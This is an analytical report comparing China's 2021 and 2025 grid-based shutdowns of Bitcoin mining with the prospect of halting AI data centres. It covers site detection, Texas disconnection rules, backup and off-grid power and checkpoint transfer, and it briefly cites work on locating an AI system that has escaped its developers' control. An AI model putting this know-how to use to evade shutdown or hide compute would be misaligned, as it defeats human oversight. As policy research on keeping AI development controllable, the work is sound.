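Reports of a new crackdown in Xinjiang appeared on 13 December 2025. A day or two later, Kong Jianping of the chip company Nano Labs wrote that the network had lost about 100 EH/s of computing power, roughly 8 percent, in a day, and that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. ForkLog reported that other industry estimates ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 machines.

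Unnamed industry sources supported the higher estimate. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, cited one who said about 100 EH/s was going offline. The seven-day average hashrate had fallen by 5.6 percent in three days, from 1,125 to 1,062 EH/s.

Neither fall is strong evidence. Estimates for two successive days typically differ by about 12 percent by chance, so a one-day drop of 8 percent means very little. The fall in the weekly average is less likely to be chance, but it can't show where the machines were. The claim also requires each of the 400,000 machines to make about 250 trillion guesses per second while drawing little more than 3 kilowatts, which only the newest and most efficient models could do.

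TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) found that hashrate fell most steeply on 15 December at pools that mainly serve North American miners. Foundry USA lost about 180 EH/s within hours, and Foundry and another pool, Luxor, together lost about 200 EH/s. TheEnergyMag concluded that people had probably confused unrelated events outside China with the crackdown, and it lowered the estimated Chinese loss to about 20 EH/s.

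The lower figure is more credible because it is based on where computing power fell, while the higher one comes from a noisy daily estimate and anonymous sources. Some farms in Xinjiang probably lost power, since Coinlive also reported that the authorities had cut off farms in Changji. A loss of 20 EH/s would be less than 2 percent of the network and about an eighth of China's estimated mining. It is unclear how much of the rest was still running in 2026.

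## What the cases show about the speed of halting computing through the grid

Nineteen days after the directive of 21 May 2021, officials ordered the mining farms in Xinjiang's Zhundong park to shut down. Sichuan issued its notice on day 28 and set a deadline of day 30 for 26 named companies. The lowest one-day estimate of Bitcoin's global computing power was for day 37, 27 June.

The other provinces fit this timetable less well. The table compares all five.

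| | Inner Mongolia | Qinghai | Xinjiang (Zhundong) | Yunnan | Sichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | 9 March | 9 June | 9 June | Reported 12 June | 18 June |
| Days from directive | 73 before | 19 after | 19 after | 22 after | 28 after |
| Deadline | End of April | None for farms; officials to report by 20 June | 2 p.m. the same day | Inspections by end of June | 20 June for 26 companies; others once found |
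| Notice given | 52 days | Not stated | Hours | None for farms on unauthorised power | 2 days |
| Issued by | Development and reform commission, industry department, energy bureau | Industry department | Changji's development and reform commission | Energy bureau | Development and reform commission, energy bureau |
| Who had to act | Prefectures and counties | Local authorities | Park's management committee | Local energy departments | Local governments, power companies |
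| How farms got power | Grid company, for at least 21 farms | Not documented | Coal-fired plants in the park | Often directly from hydropower stations | Grid company for most of the 26; direct supply for many small farms |
| Documented result | 45 farms closed by September | None | Large Chinese pools down 11% to 30% in a day | 246 stations told to stop by end of September | Heishui farm and others closed by 20 June |

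Zhundong and Sichuan are the only places where a short deadline coincided with a measured fall in computing power, so they provide most of the evidence about speed. Computing power hit a low on day 37, partly by chance, and its seven-day average was lowest on 3 July (day 43). That average takes a week to reflect a closure in full, so most closures had probably happened by about day 36.

### Where the time went

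To close farms through their power supply, officials have to decide to act, find the farms and issue an order. Someone then disconnects each farm or switches off its machines, and the effect shows up in the data some time later. The next table gives the time taken by the steps that have dates. "Deciding" is the time from 21 May to the order, except in Inner Mongolia.

| | Deciding | Finding the farms | Order to deadline |
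|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | About 18 months from the first inspections to the ban | Months for the first 21 disguised farms | 52 days |
| Qinghai | 19 days | Unknown | No deadline for farms |
| Xinjiang (Zhundong) | 19 days | Probably little: the farms stood in one park | Hours |
| Yunnan | 22 days | About 110 days | Immediate once found |
| Sichuan | 28 days | Up to 24 days, while officials were deciding | 2 days |

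Deciding whether to cut the power was the slowest step in Inner Mongolia, Zhundong and Sichuan, while finding the mines was the slowest in Yunnan. Sichuan's power companies were already identifying miners while officials weighed the cost of a ban, so the search added little to the total time.

The agencies took almost no time to issue the orders, because they sent them to organisations they already dealt with. The mining pools' figures fell within hours, but averages for the whole network took about a week to show the effect.

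The decision took longer than the table suggests, about two years if counted from April 2019, when the NDRC proposed eliminating the mining industry. The NDRC then dropped the idea. Fortune (2021) reported that the central government had discouraged mining for years while authorities in some remote areas welcomed it for the revenue.

Officials can also decide much faster than the 19 to 28 days that provinces took in the summer of 2021. In April of that year, Xinjiang's cryptocurrency farms lost power six days after the coal mine in Hutubi flooded, so officials took less than a week to decide to inspect the power stations. They saw coal-mine safety as urgent, whereas in May and June they were weighing a ban against local income and surplus hydropower.

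### How long disconnection takes

Officials seem able to stop a farm within hours once they have decided to and know where it is. In Zhundong, the pools' figures had dropped sharply by about five hours after the deadline. Sichuan's Heishui farm, which drew well over 100 megawatts at its peak, shut down in one evening. In April, most of Xinjiang's farms stopped within about a day of the government's announcement, without their owners' consent.

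Inner Mongolia's 52 days don't contradict this. The agencies there chose a distant deadline, and nothing about the equipment required one.

Yunnan is a better counterexample because officials had to reach a hydropower station before they could disconnect a cable, which itself takes minutes. One mine owner lost power within days of the notice, but Yingjiang county was still ordering its stations to stop in late August. For scattered farms on private supply, finding and disconnecting them was almost a single step, and it took months.

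Cutting power to one farm also takes less time than cutting it across a province. The network's seven-day average hash rate kept falling for about two weeks after Sichuan's order. Part of that delay comes from the averaging, but the closures may still have taken a week or more to complete.

### Cut off or switched off

No public record from a power company shows when anyone disconnected a mining farm in 2021. A farm's computing power and electricity use fall to zero whether the power company opens a breaker or the farm's staff shut down the machines, so the hashrate and monthly electricity data can't show which happened.

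Press reports suggest that some companies acted before anyone cut their power, such as Huobi in May and probably the Heishui farm in June.

The same problem came up in December 2025. TheEnergyMag called it plausible that some Xinjiang miners had switched off over a weekend to avoid notice during inspections and restarted when officials lost interest. An outsider who saw the dip and recovery could easily mistake them for chance or for a disconnection that officials later reversed.

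Threats work quickly on people who believe them. Mine owners had good reason to believe them in June 2021, because the power companies had orders to cut them off. But their compliance doesn't show how fast officials could have stopped an owner who refused. The April outage is the best evidence of that speed, because the mines stopped regardless of what their owners wanted, though accounts differ on whether power stations cut them off or ran out of coal.

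Time-stamped substation records would settle whether the mines stopped because a breaker opened or because staff shut the machines down. An open breaker stops everything on the line at once, while staff usually take longer to shut down thousands of machines. State Grid presumably has such records for its customers in Sichuan but has not published them.

### Why some orders worked so fast

State ownership helped because State Grid's managers answer to the central government, which had called for the crackdown. They were unlikely to refuse an order just to keep the income from miners. But ownership can't explain the differences between provinces. Inner Mongolia's government owned the grid in the west of the region and still closed mining farms slowly. Yunnan's grid company is also state-owned, but it could not disconnect farms it had never supplied.

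Owners also had months of warning. Inner Mongolia had banned mining in March, and after 21 May owners everywhere in China could expect similar bans. The warning probably reduced resistance and gave owners time to arrange trucks. But mining could stop quickly without it. Computing power at Chinese pools fell about as fast in April, when owners had about a day's warning.

Customer records explain more of the difference in speed. Sichuan and Yunnan are neighbours with plenty of hydropower, and they acted within a week of each other, but only Sichuan's officials could start from a grid company's list of suspected mines. The comparison isn't perfect, since Yunnan targeted only unauthorised supply, and Sichuan's unregistered farms may have lasted as long as Yunnan's. But that also suggests that farms on the grid company's books were the easiest to stop quickly.

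Farms outside those records were also the hardest to keep closed. Fortune (2022) reported that some miners operating in China after the ban used off-grid electricity to avoid alerting the authorities.

### The comparison with AI

An AI data centre is a building full of chips that train or run artificial intelligence models. Like a mining farm, it uses a great deal of electricity for computation. Few people writing about how governments could halt AI development have used the Chinese ban as a precedent, though it might seem an obvious one.

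*Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data centre industry, mentions the ban in an appendix. It infers that Chinese mining once used about 5 gigawatts, but doesn't discuss how officials shut it down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for large AI training runs. The precedents it names are nuclear non-proliferation, chemical weapons control, financial regulation and emergency mobilisation.

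George and colleagues compare mining with AI at length, but their focus is carbon emissions, not the speed of a shutdown. They point out that both industries need electricity around the clock and operate where it is cheap. Mining farms often consist of containers that owners can move quickly, whereas AI data centres have more fixed equipment, such as advanced cooling systems and fibre-optic connections.

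Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) reach a conclusion about AI similar to the one from China in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, though they don't cite the mining ban. They judge that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward if the systems run only in data centres, but that finding the hardware running a system that has escaped its developers' control could be "effectively impossible", especially if copies have spread to personal computers.

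In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how an international agreement on AI might fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. They expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable first. They argue that monitoring known sites remains possible, partly because the power to all the chips in a building can be cut from a single point.

### Finding a data centre

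The largest AI data centres are at least as easy to find as China's largest mines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, roughly that of the Heishui farm at its peak. A site of that size needs large transmission lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says such lines are visible even in public satellite images and that any large data centre is unlikely to get its power through buried ones.

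According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 246 hydropower stations in Yunnan supplied a little under one megawatt each on average, enough for about 700 of these chips, so most would have been well below that limit.

Chips are also becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a yearly improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times. After five years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site could do as much computing as a 100-megawatt site does today, so a search based on electricity use would miss much more computing power.

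Sales records offer another way to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch had matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, and officials need to know which building a chip is in to cut its power. Epoch looked only for large sites, and a government with access to permits and electricity contracts should be able to locate more of the chips.

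A government may also lack information about sites it knows of. In August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a grid connection. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects that failed to disclose their ownership, finances and water use could be refused a connection. Officials can disconnect a site without knowing who owns it, but they need to know the owner to deliver an order or to find the same company's other sites.

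### Rules for disconnecting large loads

Texas law also includes a power to disconnect data centres. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, in force since June 2025, applies to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes the law's best-known provision as a "kill switch" that lets ERCOT disconnect large users remotely when the grid is under extreme stress.

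The text is narrower than the nickname suggests. It covers customers on high-voltage lines who connect after 31 December 2025, with exceptions for certain critical industrial and natural gas sites. The local utility must have a procedure for cutting their supply during "firm load shed", an emergency in which the grid operator cuts off paying customers to prevent a wider blackout. The utility must install any necessary equipment before it connects the customer. The text does not let ERCOT disconnect a data centre because of what its computers are doing.

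Separate rules apply to data centres that share a connection with an existing power station. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer* implements this part of the law. The commission first tested it in two cases in 2026, both involving AI data centres planned beside a wind farm in the Texas Panhandle.

In July it ruled on the second of these data centres, a 260-megawatt site whose operator must be able to cut the entire load within 30 minutes in an emergency. According to Utility Dive's *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (2026), the order allows physical disconnection at the breaker if necessary, and ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The operator is not paid for stopping.

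The developers objected that the two data centres would together have to cut 525.5 megawatts, though the wind farm can produce only 265.5. According to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, by the law firm White & Case, the commission sided with ERCOT because if only one data centre stopped, the other could use the wind farm's output and the grid would get nothing. ERCOT also warned that developers could otherwise pair a huge data centre with a small generator, leaving most of the load as demand that ERCOT could not curtail.

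The legal requirement of thirty minutes is shorter than any fixed deadline in the Chinese orders, although Sichuan and Yunnan also called for some farms to lose power immediately once found. The data centre was still only planned, so its actual shutdown time had not been measured. The decision was slow, as in China. The order came 196 days after the companies applied on 9 January, and followed an ERCOT study that can take up to 120 days. However, that decision was about connecting a customer, and an emergency order under the rule would need no new hearing.

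A government that wanted to stop AI computing for another reason would need a different legal basis. Private utilities have contracts to honour, and a data centre's owner could ask a court to block the order. Sichuan's mine owners lobbied for more time, but press accounts of the 2021 closures don't mention any lawsuits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, asks whether a US president could halt AI development "tomorrow" and who would carry out the order. Until a government has answered these questions, it will probably take longer to decide on a shutdown than to disconnect the data centres.

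Deciding to cut power to a data centre would also be harder because more people depend on its machines. Nobody outside the industry needed a particular Chinese mine to keep running, but a data centre may serve businesses and public services alongside the work officials want to stop, and cutting the power stops all of it.

### Backup and on-site power

Mining farms had little reason to buy backup generators, since an interruption cost them only income. Data centres commonly have batteries and generators that keep computers running when the grid fails. Cutting grid power to a data centre may therefore not stop the computing until the fuel runs out or someone orders the operator to shut down.

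The Texas law covers large customers whose backup generators can supply at least half of their demand. In an emergency, ERCOT may have the utility require them either to run those generators or to reduce their load. Both relieve the grid, which is the purpose of the rule, but the first option allows a site with enough generators to keep all its computers running.

On-site power stations could make it even harder to halt computing through the grid. White & Case reports that 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines are under construction at the wind farm site. ERCOT can't stop computers that run on those turbines by opening a breaker on its own network. Yunnan's officials had the same difficulty with hydropower stations, although a large gas plant is far easier to find than a small dam, and its gas supply can also be shut off.

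The disconnection rules may even encourage this kind of supply. Chris Talley, a co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that the July order in effect requires data centres beside power stations to have "full backup capacity", enough to run off-grid for a meaningful time. Talley called this an untested assumption. White & Case thinks the 30-minute rule could lead developers to build long-lasting energy storage or sites with no grid connection.

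### Stopping and restarting a training run

Bitcoin miners lose no unfinished work when the power goes off. Training an AI model is different, because each step builds on earlier ones and a run can last for months. Developers regularly save a copy of the model's state, known as a checkpoint, so that they can resume after a fault. If they save once an hour, a sudden power cut destroys half an hour of work on average. With 30 minutes' warning, they may be able to save first and lose almost nothing.

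Crusoe, the company developing the Texas data centres, argued that a 30-minute shutdown could still cause hardware to fail across its server clusters and destroy data. The commission didn't consider this a reason to relax the rule. It treated the danger as a commercial risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection to the grid.

Checkpoints make a stop easier for a government to order, but also easier to reverse. When the power returns, the developer can continue from the last saved point. The developer may not have to wait for that, because it can send a checkpoint over a network to another data centre with suitable chips. Chinese mine owners had to truck their machines to a new site or ship them abroad, which took weeks or months. George and colleagues make a related point about emissions, noting that cloud companies can shift AI work between countries without moving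 their data centres.

AI chips can also switch to other work. Ethereum's miners mostly used graphics chips, which are similar to those in AI data centres. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum's developers replaced mining with a method that needs very little computing, and Ethereum mining stopped at once. George and colleagues found that computing power on other cryptocurrencies that compatible hardware could mine rose almost immediately, by about 30 percent of what Ethereum had lost. The percentage is rough because the currencies use different puzzles. Bitcoin's computing power barely changed, since graphics chips can't mine it profitably.
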